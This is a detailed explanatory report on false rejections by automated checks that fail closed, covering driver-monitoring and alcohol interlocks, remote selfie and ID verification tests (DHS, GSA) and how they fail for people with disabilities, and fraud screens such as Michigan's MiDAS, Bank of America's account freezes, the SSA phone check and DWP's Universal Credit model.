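The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require distraction warning systems to be designed to minimise false positives in real driving. A driver can silence a drowsiness or distraction warning, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. In March 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a distraction rule based on the European one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

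Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that gives cars safety stars, awards points for driver monitoring only if the system works for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, for all six skin tones on the Fitzpatrick scale, and for people wearing clear glasses or face masks (*Driver Engagement Protocol*, 2026). The system is allowed to fail when the driver has dark sunglasses, a hat, thick eyelash make-up or a fringe over the eyes, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds. This is a sensible default for an alarm, because the driver loses some protection but isn't blamed for the camera's blocked view.

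Other parts of the protocol could make a misreading worse for the driver. Drivers must not be able to adjust the system's sensitivity. When the system classifies someone as drowsy or asleep, the car must prepare to brake or correct its steering earlier, and the driver may not cancel this manually. Euro NCAP lets the car return to normal once the system classifies the driver as attentive, partly to allow for false detections. But if the system misread the driver because of the shape of their eyes, its next reading will probably be wrong too.

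Carmakers supply most of the evidence themselves. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests acceptable false alarm rates of 0.5 an hour for impairment (which includes drowsiness), 0.005 for sleep and 0.001 for an unresponsive driver, but states that these are not pass marks. The rates are averages over all driving hours, so if ten people share the driving equally and one of them gets all the false alarms, an average of 0.5 an hour means five an hour for that person.

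The suggested test for false alarms is also too small to check the lower rates. It involves 60 to 200 hours of driving, and the indicative figures include just one person with eyelid openings of 6 to 8 millimetres. Even if nobody triggers a false "unresponsive" alarm in 200 hours, the true rate could be as high as 0.015 an hour, 15 times the suggested figure.

Euro NCAP's laboratories then make spot checks. Under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver wears a randomly chosen accessory, such as a cap or sunglasses, and closes both eyes to see whether the alarm sounds on time. Test drivers also note false warnings on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if the problems are serious. But the procedure only requires the test driver's features to fall within the listed ranges, so a laboratory may never test the system with a narrow-eyed driver.

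China's recommended standard, in force since 2023, has a similar gap. Deans and colleagues report that it requires at least 95% accuracy in tests with a robot that closes its eyes, yawns and mimes smoking. The standard specifies the robot's eyes, so the tests measure accuracy on only one artificial face.

### What owners do about false alarms

The best evidence from ordinary drivers is about Subaru's system. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino surveyed 3,475 American owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, 2025). Just over a third of those who used the system had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days. Among those who had, 81% said they had at some point received one when they were not drowsy, and 12% said they had received one when they were about to fall asleep.

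About 87% of owners drove with the system on for most or all trips, and 70% wanted it in their next car, even though 44% found the alerts annoying. Only 4% of those with a driver profile had used it to switch monitoring off. Their main reasons were too many alerts (41%) and annoyance (40%), while 9% said it did not work well with glasses.

Cox and colleagues suggest that people who switch the system off may be those who would benefit most from it, since frequent alerts can mean frequent distraction. Frequent alerts can also mean that the camera misreads the driver's face. These two groups need opposite remedies, but the survey can't distinguish them because it didn't ask about eye shape or ethnicity. The owners who responded were also not typical, since only 1.7% of those invited completed the survey and most were over 60. People are also poor judges of their own sleepiness, so some of the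 alerts the owners dismissed may have been correct.

### Gates that can stop the car

An alarm becomes a gate when the car withholds something until the driver passes the check. Automated lane-keeping, which lets drivers take their attention off the road on some motorways, already works this way. Deans and colleagues quote the UN rule, under which the system must presume that the driver is unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Without them, it warns the driver and then asks for a takeover within 15 seconds. A driver with narrow eyes can still pass by moving their head or using the controls, and the worst result of a false rejection is that an alert person has to drive.

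Breath-alcohol interlocks, which many courts and licensing authorities require for people with drink-driving convictions, can prevent a trip altogether. The driver blows into a tube, and the engine will not start if the alcohol reading is too high or the sample is inadequate. Because the device needs air from deep in the lungs, it typically requires a steady breath of more than a litre. Some people with severe asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease cannot manage that even when sober, so the device keeps the engine off without having measured their alcohol level.

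Raising the permitted alcohol level would not help these drivers, because they fail before the device gets a usable reading. Some authorities allow a smaller breath or grant a medical exemption, but both weaken the check. A shallow breath tends to contain less alcohol than a deep one, so the device may pass someone who is over the limit, and an exempt driver is not checked.

Under the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, must require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impairment passively, without a breath tube, and then prevents or limits driving. NHTSA issued an advance notice in January 2024 that covered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction, and received more than 18,000 comments. It missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule and instead sent Congress a progress report that month, which gave no expected date. It had still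 not issued the rule when Deans and colleagues published their review in June 2025.

The case for such a gate is strong. In *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance*, Brown, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note that 13,524 Americans died in 2022 in crashes where at least one driver was at or above the usual legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol. They gave 36 people alcohol and had them drive a simulator at four levels of intoxication, after a sober drive for comparison. The only two consistent signs of alcohol were narrower eyes and more staring at the centre of the road. Brown and colleagues conclude that these eye measures cannot reliably identify drunk drivers without other information, so a camera may not be accurate enough to act on.

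As with drowsiness, allowing for differences between individuals helped. A general model explained 36% of the variation in how much people weaved in their lane, and a model that accounted for each driver's normal behaviour explained 56%. But an ordinary car may never get a sober baseline from a stranger or a new owner. The experiment also always put the sober drive first, so fatigue may have caused some of the narrowing. Only one participant had the darkest of the six skin types.

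Even a very accurate gate would stop many sober people because Americans drive so much. The table assumes that 240 million drivers make 600 million car trips a day, both approximate figures.

| Wrongful stops per trip | Wrongful stops per day | Average for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 million | 9 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600,000 | about 1 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 1 every 11 years |
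| 1 in 1 million | 600 | 1 every 1,100 years |

For comparison, Euro NCAP's strictest suggested rate, one false "unresponsive" alarm in 1,000 hours, would mean about 200,000 wrongful stops a day if trips average 20 minutes. That rate may be tolerable when the driver can dismiss the alarm by looking up, but much less so when the car will not start. Grzelak and Brandao point to emergencies such as labour or a serious injury.

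The right-hand column is based on the assumption that errors affect drivers at random. If errors instead come from lasting features of a person's face, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that 240,000 people can never start their cars while everyone else has no trouble.

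## Identity checks that reject genuine people

Many banks, employers and benefits agencies now confirm the identity of people they never meet by asking for a photo of an identity card and a selfie. Software then judges whether the card is genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether the selfie shows a live person. This makes it harder for criminals to open accounts or claim benefits in other people's names. The check fails closed, and a genuine person can fail it at any of these steps.

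### From the card to the live face

The first step is to photograph the person's identity card and then their face, each lined up inside a frame that an app displays on the screen. Software checks whether each picture is sharp and complete, and prompts the person to retake it if it is not. The person may keep trying until the session expires or they give up, without ever being refused outright. This is most likely with a poor camera, a dark room or eyesight too weak to see the frame.

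Next, software examines the card for signs of forgery. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), a specification from an industry group, covers counterfeits, altered genuine cards, and "document liveness", meaning that the original card is physically present. Genuine cards vary a lot in design, and the software may handle some designs badly. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a public test of identity-check software with 1,000 real and 1,000 fake state ID cards. Accuracy depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture (Biometric Update, *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*), so a person can fail this step because of where they live.

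The software must then find the small portrait on the card, crop it and convert it into a template, which is a list of numbers describing the face. If it can't, there is nothing to compare with the selfie, and a fail-closed gate treats the missing score as a failed match. In the same DHS test, this extraction step caused 55% of the errors in matching selfies to cards. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that many systems had trouble with extraction.

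Software scores how closely the selfie resembles the photo on the identity card. A genuine person fails if their score is below the threshold, perhaps because age, illness or surgery has changed their face since the photo was taken.

The last step is the liveness check, which tests whether the image comes from a live person rather than a photo, mask or injected video. In an active check, the person has to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive check analyses an ordinary selfie. In the DHS test, active checks wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Some of that gap may come from difficulty understanding the prompt or responding in time, rather than from how the software analyses faces.

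### The 2025 federal rally

DHS repeated the tests on newer products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It tested matching, document validation and liveness separately and kept the vendors anonymous. For each measure, it set a "threshold" for acceptable performance and a stricter "goal". The table shows how many systems met the thresholds.

| Component | Systems tested | Acceptable false rejection | Acceptable false rejection and false acceptance |
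|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to an ID | 16 | at least 10 | 10 |
| Document validation | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 | at least 1 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Matching was the strongest component. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part, using three phone models. Five systems met all the goals. Shufti, one of the five vendors, said its system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.68% of genuine users. But three of the 16 systems rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist at the test facility, suggested that some systems had high rejection rates because of their configuration or trouble processing the images. A wrong setting is easy to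 fix once noticed, but a bank that bought such a system without testing it would first learn of the problem from its customers.

In the rally, the median system was also 11 times as likely to accept an impostor who was demographically similar to the victim as it was to accept a random one. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates when tested against similar impostors. An operator could respond by raising the threshold for a match, but the system would then reject more genuine users.

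Document validation went much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the seven systems rejected over 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. It was therefore over three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine ID. Another system rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fakes.

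It is unclear how many card designs these systems were tested on. Biometric Update mentions IDs from Maryland and California, while *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), by Microblink, which sells document checks, refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. If the genuine cards came from only two states, the results are weak evidence of how the systems treat people with less common cards.

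Liveness results fell between the other two. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems kept wrongful rejections within the threshold, but only one also stopped enough attacks. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% DHS limit. Another, from the French company Idemia, met every threshold. It rejected 4.8% of genuine users, let through 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds on average.

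The published accounts contain few results by demographic group. Matching systems from a couple of vendors failed more often to extract the portrait from an ID for some groups, while most systems had low failure rates for everyone. Paravision, which supplied the best passive liveness system, says DHS again found that some active systems had higher error rates for older users. Paravision competes with the vendors of those systems, but the finding agrees with the earlier test.

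### How small errors add up

A person has to pass every step, so the shares of people who pass each one multiply. Suppose a company combines a matcher that rejects 0.7% of genuine users, a document check that rejects 3.15%, and a liveness check that rejects 4.8%. The first is Shufti's rally figure, rounded, and the last is Idemia's. The document figure is only an illustration. The combined rejection rate is:

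1 − (0.993 × 0.9685 × 0.952) = 0.084, or about 8.4%

This assumes that the failures are independent, so that failing one step makes a person no more likely to fail another. They probably aren't, because a bad camera can spoil both the card photo and the selfie. If no one failed more than one step, the total would be 8.65%. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, everyone who failed the matcher or the document check would also fail the liveness check, and the total would be 4.8%. Overlap lowers the total but makes the remaining cases harder to fix, because a better matcher alone doesn't help someone who fails all three steps.

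A gap between groups at one step also creates a gap in the whole check. If the liveness check in the example rejected 9% of younger adults and 20% of older ones, as in the earlier DHS test, the whole check would reject about 12% and 23%, even if the other two steps rejected both groups at the same rate.

DHS has also assessed combinations of real document, matching and liveness software. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median of 3,024 combinations accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. If each of three steps rejected about 23% of the people who reached it, about 46% would pass all three.

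SAIC is the contractor whose laboratory runs these tests for DHS, and the figures appear in an article promoting independent testing as a paid service. The median also covers every combination, including ones that no careful buyer would choose. For instance, the worst matcher in the earlier DHS test matched nobody, so any combination that included it would reject everyone. The 46% therefore describes what a buyer might get by choosing components at random, not what happens to applicants at a typical bank.

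### Nearly 4,000 people with their own phones

For complete products, the best evidence comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 3,991 people across the US. GSA recruited them through community outreach, social media and survey panels between August 2023 and April 2024. They worked through the verification steps on their own, not in a laboratory (GSA, *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*).

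Each participant used their own phone to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. GSA gave the products animal names to hide the vendors' identities. A rejection at any step counted as a failure. Staff reviewed every transaction by hand to keep fraud out of the results. They also added some known fraudulent attempts so that a vendor could not do well just by approving everyone.

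| Product | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the study's margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None reported |

Hedgehog rejected about half of everybody, which shows why a gate should not be judged only by the gaps between groups. The "None" entries are also uncertain, because a larger study might have found more differences. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin, which made the margins wide, and that group's rejection rates for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger were all close to the upper limit.

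The rejection rates are for a single try. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not clean the lens or move to a window and try again after a rejection. However, the results leave out people who abandoned the study, and they may have had more trouble than those who finished.

Fatima and colleagues also did not report how well each product caught fraud. Marmot may have had the lowest rejection rate because it was the best product or because it had the most lenient settings. They argue that even a rate of 10% has to be compared with the alternatives. An office visit is less convenient, and a check based only on a name, birth date and social security number is easier for a criminal to pass.

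The paper does not break the failures down by step, so it doesn't show whether Dingo's problem was in the face match, the liveness check or the photograph, each of which would need a different fix. A GSA spokesperson said a final report in 2025 would include that breakdown, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024).

### Why a good matcher can sit inside a bad check

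Three of GSA's five products used face-matching algorithms that NIST, the US standards institute, had already tested. Yet all five products rejected more than 10% of genuine people, while good algorithms tested alone reject about 1% or fewer. Part of the difference arises because people must pass several steps, each of which can reject them. Three steps that each rejected 3.6% of genuine people would be enough to produce Marmot's 10.5% rejection rate.

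NIST tests face-matching software on stored collections of images, such as visa and border photos. These collections leave out people who could not take a usable picture or whose ID card the software could not read. A test of the whole process counts these people and covers the phones and rooms that customers actually use.

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) showed how much the surroundings can matter to passive liveness software in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They tested nine commercial systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, each of whom used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. For the first set of pictures, a staff member guided the volunteer under office lighting and asked for another shot if the first was poor. The second set used the same procedure in near darkness. For the third, volunteers followed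 on-screen instructions and an app took the picture automatically, as it would for a customer at home.

The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. When a system returned no answer, the researchers counted that as a rejection, as a fail-closed gate would.

| Conditions | Predicted rejection rate for a typical system | Systems under 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|
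| Office light, staff guidance | 1.4% | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture | 2.8% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, staff guidance | 5.4% | 1 of 9 |

Some individual results were far more extreme than the averages. One system rejected nobody in office light on any phone, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of the iPhone pictures, 38% of the Pixel pictures and 4% of the Samsung ones. A bank that tested it only on Samsung phones would have found a modest problem. Another system was erratic in all conditions and rejected more Samsung pictures in good light (44%) than in the dark (16%). Overall, the phone mattered almost as much as the vendor. The test covered three recent models out of the thousands that people own.

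The effect of automatic capture is a little less certain than the effect of darkness, because that part of the test removed the staff member and also changed the lighting, which was warmer and came more from the front. But the direction of the effect makes sense, since a staff member who says "hold still" and checks the picture prevents the failures that a customer would have alone.

Howard and colleagues point out that false rejections can also weaken security. Genuine users greatly outnumber attackers, so most complaints to an operator will be about false rejections. The operator may then loosen the checks for everyone, including people in good light who had no trouble, and the system would catch fewer attacks even under ideal conditions. Operators can avoid this by choosing software that works in poor light. One of the nine systems did, rejecting no more than 2% of genuine users on any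 phone in any setting.

FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which sets out test procedures for face verification products, makes its evaluation of demographic differences optional, so buyers can't assume that a certified product has been tested for them.

### Faces that differ from the photo or from the norm

All of these tests sort people by broad traits such as age, sex, race or skin tone, so their averages can hide failures on unusual faces. In 2019 *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* predicted that face recognition might work poorly for people with conditions such as cleft lip or achondroplasia if developers left them out of training and testing. Researchers have still done very little to measure whether it does.

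The campaign group Face Equality International ran a survey in 2024 and received 60 usable responses from people with facial differences, including scars, birthmarks, skin conditions and partial paralysis. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports these results for people who had tried each technology:

| Technology | Never worked | Worked occasionally | Always worked |
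|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 27% |
| Bank apps and similar secure apps | 14% | 4% | 21% |
| Unlocking a phone | 8% | 14% | 19% |

These figures don't measure how common the problem is. The group advertised the survey through its own social media and that of its members and supporters, and people who had been turned away had more reason to answer. The 14% for bank apps represents eight people at most. The survey had no comparison group, and e-gates also fail for plenty of travellers without facial differences. Respondents often did not know whether their face or an unrelated fault had caused a failure.

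The survey does describe several ways a check can fail. One respondent found that banking apps generally worked if they relied on the phone's own Face ID, but one bank required its own face recognition, which could not recognise the respondent and so blocked them from making transfers. The face and presumably the phone were the same, so the choice of software made the difference. Another person was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office disabled face recognition. A third could not register for an online medical service because the software would not match their face to their ID, and gave up after filing a support ticket.

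Rejecting a genuine person can harm them beyond the service that runs the check. One respondent had a job offer that depended on a criminal-record check. They could not upload their identification to the required apps, which did not accept their face as real. They said this was affecting their income.

Some failures depend on when the check takes place. A respondent whose face was changing said they tried to travel while their passport was fairly new, because an e-gate might not recognise them when the passport was close to expiring. Others had conditions that came and went, or had trouble at different stages of healing. A check that works for these people in March may fail in June, and more training data about their condition would not update an old passport photo.

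Liveness checks may add a separate obstacle. The British website Interface notes that people with scarring or Moebius syndrome, a condition that weakens or paralyses facial muscles, can have difficulty with systems that ask them to blink. A person who cannot close an eye will fail such a test however good the camera is. In the Face Equality International survey, people whose condition affected their facial movement seemed to have trouble with more kinds of technology, but the group says it had too few responses to be sure. People who rated their difference as barely noticeable also reported failures, so operators can't rely on staff to spot who will need help.

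Face recognition can also fail on unusual faces by accepting the wrong person. In *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome*, Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues (2024) tested five face-recognition algorithms on YouTube pictures of 98 people with the syndrome. Accuracy fell significantly, mostly because the algorithms mistook one person for another. At a bank, the greater danger for these customers would be an impostor getting into their account. A stricter threshold would protect them better, but it would also reject more people whose faces no longer resemble their photo.

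### Instructions that a blind person cannot see

Blind people can have trouble before any software examines their face or card, because they can't see the outline an app draws on the screen or its instruction to "move closer". Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, most of whom used US government services such as Social Security. One had repeatedly failed to upload pictures of her ID and could no longer get her benefit letters or notifications online. Another failed the automated image-quality check every time and got no explanation that a screen reader could read aloud.

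One man had worked out that he could steady the camera, photograph the card, and then run the picture through text-recognition or AI software to check that it showed the right side. This sometimes worked, but the extra software could also fail, and many applicants don't have the skills to do this.

The barrier comes largely from the design of the app. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems*, a summary of the study, notes that participants could use Apple's Face ID, which guides people with sound and vibration. They found the face check run by ID.me, which verifies identities for government agencies, effectively inaccessible because it relies on visual guidance. An app that said "tilt the card left" aloud would help blind users take a usable picture without making the check less strict about forged cards or wrong faces.

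Spoken guidance may not solve every problem. The 2019 roadmap also warned that blind people might not hold their face at the angle the software expects, might wear dark glasses, or might have differences in their eyes. *Biometrics*, a small 2018 trial, found that the software detected the faces of all participants with visual disabilities but made errors in 40% of their verifications on one visit and 80% on the next. The control group's rates were 24% and 25%. Face matching has improved enormously since then, so the trial is better evidence of a problem worth testing than of today's error rates.

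Oommen and Sharma's study does not give those rates either. They recruited participants through mailing lists, and two of the 16 reported no difficulties. They also analysed 219 Reddit posts, but nearly half concerned fraud and impersonation, and only four were about screen readers or visual puzzles. The study relies mostly on the interviews, which describe how people get stuck but cannot show how many people this happens to.

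Several participants relied on the telephone instead, which AI-generated voices have made less secure. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration removed telephone verification for many services, so people had to use its website or visit an office. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the in-person requirement. At an office, one participant found a check-in terminal with no raised buttons or braille. She had to bring a friend to read the screen, and then had to say her Social Security number out loud in the waiting room.

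## Fraud screens that freeze accounts and benefits

Fraud screening software scores a payment, an account or a benefit claim for signs of deception. If the score is high, the bank or agency may ask for more evidence, delay the money or stop it. Unlike a selfie check, this screening usually happens out of the person's sight, and they can't try again with a better photo, because the score depends on their records.

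### How software scores a claim

The simplest screens apply rules written by staff, such as "flag any bank account that receives benefits for more than three people". These rules are easy to explain, and staff can write one within hours of noticing an attack. But the example above would flag a large family as well as a criminal gang.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of fraud because it measures how far a case departs from what is usual for that person or for people in general. The Social Security Administration (2025), which runs the US state pension, uses this method on telephone claims to look for unusual patterns in a person's account. Honest people also do unusual things, such as moving house and changing banks in the same week.

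Other screens use a model trained on past cases, such as the one Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. That model was trained on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Known frauds come from cases that somebody chose to investigate, so such a model can learn investigators' habits in choosing cases as well as the signs of fraud.

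### Why an ordinary life can look suspicious

An invented identity often has a "thin file", meaning few records of past addresses, jobs or loans, but so does a person who has just turned 18, arrived in the country or left prison. Twelve claims from one address may come from a gang or from residents of a hostel. A new phone can mean that a thief has taken over an account, or that the owner broke the old one. Software that compares databases can also mistake one person with an unusual name for two, for example when one database lists "Nguyen Thi Lan" and another lists "Lan Nguyen".

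A screen can give signs too much weight when they occur together, even though each may be more common among fraudsters. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent, and a thin file, a shared address and a new phone are each four times as common in fraudulent claims as in genuine ones. For a claim with all three, a model that treats the signs as independent multiplies the odds of fraud by four for each one, from 1:99 to 64:99, which is a 39% chance. If the three signs always occurred together, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the odds would be 4:99, or a chance of about 4%. For most people the correct figure is somewhere between the two, but it could be close to 4% for residents of a refugee hostel, who may well have all three signs for the same innocent reason.

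### Why most flagged claims can be genuine

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims and 1% are fraudulent. Its screen catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine claims. The screen classifies 98% of all claims correctly, but 69% of the claims it flags are genuine.

Now suppose 100,000 of those claims come from a group with the same fraud rate, but the screen flags 6% of that group's genuine claims.

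| Claims | Frauds flagged | Genuine claims flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| The group of 100,000 | 900 | 5,940 | 87% |
| The other 900,000 | 8,100 | 13,860 | 63% |

The group makes a tenth of the claims and gets 30% of the wrongful flags.

The share of flagged people who are innocent also grows as fraud gets rarer. If only one claim in 1,000 were fraudulent, the same screen would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 19,980 genuine ones, so 96% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Other controls that deter fraud can therefore make a screen's flags less accurate.

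A flag is still a good reason for someone to review a claim, since a flagged claim in the first example is 31 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one. Reviewing 28,800 flagged claims at 20 minutes each takes 9,600 hours, or about six reviewers working for a year. If the claims all arrive in one month, as they might in a sudden recession, the agency needs more than 60 reviewers. If it freezes every flagged claim instead, it needs no reviewers until people start to complain.

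### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which handled the state's unemployment insurance, identified fraud and assessed penalties. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup on cases going back as far as 2007, so some people had to answer for claims about six years old.

In 2016 the state reviewed some of the findings and reversed 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count, reporting that the state reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent.

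The 93% error rate covers only the 22,427 cases in the first review, and it can't be applied to all 53,633 because the state did not pick those cases at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency first reviewed the cases that the computer had decided alone. It left about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement until later, and Government Technology describes their error rate as lower but still significant. Even if every finding outside the first review had been correct, 39% of the total would have been wrong.

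Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a second count, in which the state auditor found that fraud was affirmed in only 8% of appeals. This figure alone would be weak evidence, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept some from appealing in time.

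Some people cleared of fraud may have made honest mistakes, so neither count shows that all of them had received the right amount. But the state had penalised them for fraud, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Cardholders who reported a theft

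During the pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits on prepaid debit cards. A cardholder who spotted a payment they had not made could send the bank a notice of error, which the bank was legally required to investigate. The bank relied solely on an automated filter to investigate these notices, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022). The bureau's order (2022) dates the filter from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021.

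The bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes the filter as a simple set of flags that automatically triggered an account freeze. It was presumably meant to catch people who falsely reported a theft to get a refund. But real victims file the same kind of report, so someone who had lost part of their benefit to a thief could lose access to the rest by telling the bank. The bank also applied the filter to some reports it had already investigated and paid, and then denied them.

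Recovery was also difficult for cardholders, who could not report fraud online or in person. PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing* mentions long phone waits and too few agents.

The bank paid $100 million to the bureau and $125 million to a second regulator, and had to compensate customers. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to JD Supra's *CFPB fines large national bank*. The regulators found that the filter harmed "thousands of legitimate cardholders," but without the total number of freezes, this figure can't be compared with Michigan's 93% error rate.

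### A check that delayed everyone

The Social Security Administration began checking all telephone claims for fraud on 14 April 2025. Anyone it flagged had to prove their identity in person. The agency expected this to affect about 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, or 1.6%, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). But it also held every telephone claim for retirement, survivors' and some family benefits for three days so the software could run, which delayed people who had raised no suspicion.

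By May, the check had found two claims with a high probability of fraud out of more than 110,000. Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) cites an internal agency document for this figure and for the 25% slowdown in retirement claims. The agency dropped the three-day hold soon afterwards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

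The two claims were only suspected frauds, and the count leaves out any fraud the software missed and any thief the check deterred. Still, if fraud was anywhere near this rare, even a very accurate screen would mostly have flagged innocent people. A screen that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 genuine claims would have flagged about 110 of them to find the two suspicious ones.

### When a person makes the decision

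The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to score requests for advances, which are loans that support people until their first Universal Credit payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. The department's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports a median delay of one day for referred requests that staff then approve. A one-day delay can hurt someone with no money for food, but it is much milder than an open-ended freeze.

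DWP found that the requests its model flags are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a comparison sample. The share of flagged requests that are genuine also depends on how common fraud is overall. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, 97% of flagged requests are genuine. DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances is £60 million out of £800 million, or 7.5%. At that rate, 78% of flagged requests would be genuine.

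The assessment also compares groups. A referral counts as correct if the employee refuses the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
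| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

People aged 55 to 65 had more referrals and fewer correct ones. Those aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older people and said it would retrain the model.

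Referrals were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But non-UK nationals had more than twice as many referrals per request, so they also had more than twice as many wrongful ones. DWP gave this gap as one of its reasons for retraining.

It was satisfied with the result for couples because both of their ratios were below 1. That test is too lenient. Couples' referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as single claimants'. If more than 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, couples had more wrongful referrals per request than single claimants, despite fewer referrals overall.

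Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law for which DWP had enough data, so the assessment leaves out race and sex. In August 2026 a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain accepted DWP's assurance that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). This is consistent with the 2.27 in the table, because other details of a claim, such as a short work history in Britain, can differ by nationality.

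IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff again make the decisions. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals staff upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied that no such model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no figures.

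### Child Benefit and the missing return flight

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped thousands of families' Child Benefit while trying to find parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming. The Home Office compared claims with airline records and picked out people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC suspended their payments and gave them a month to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC told the public spending auditor that this was not automated decision-making because staff made each suspension. But staff acted on the match without first hearing from the claimant.

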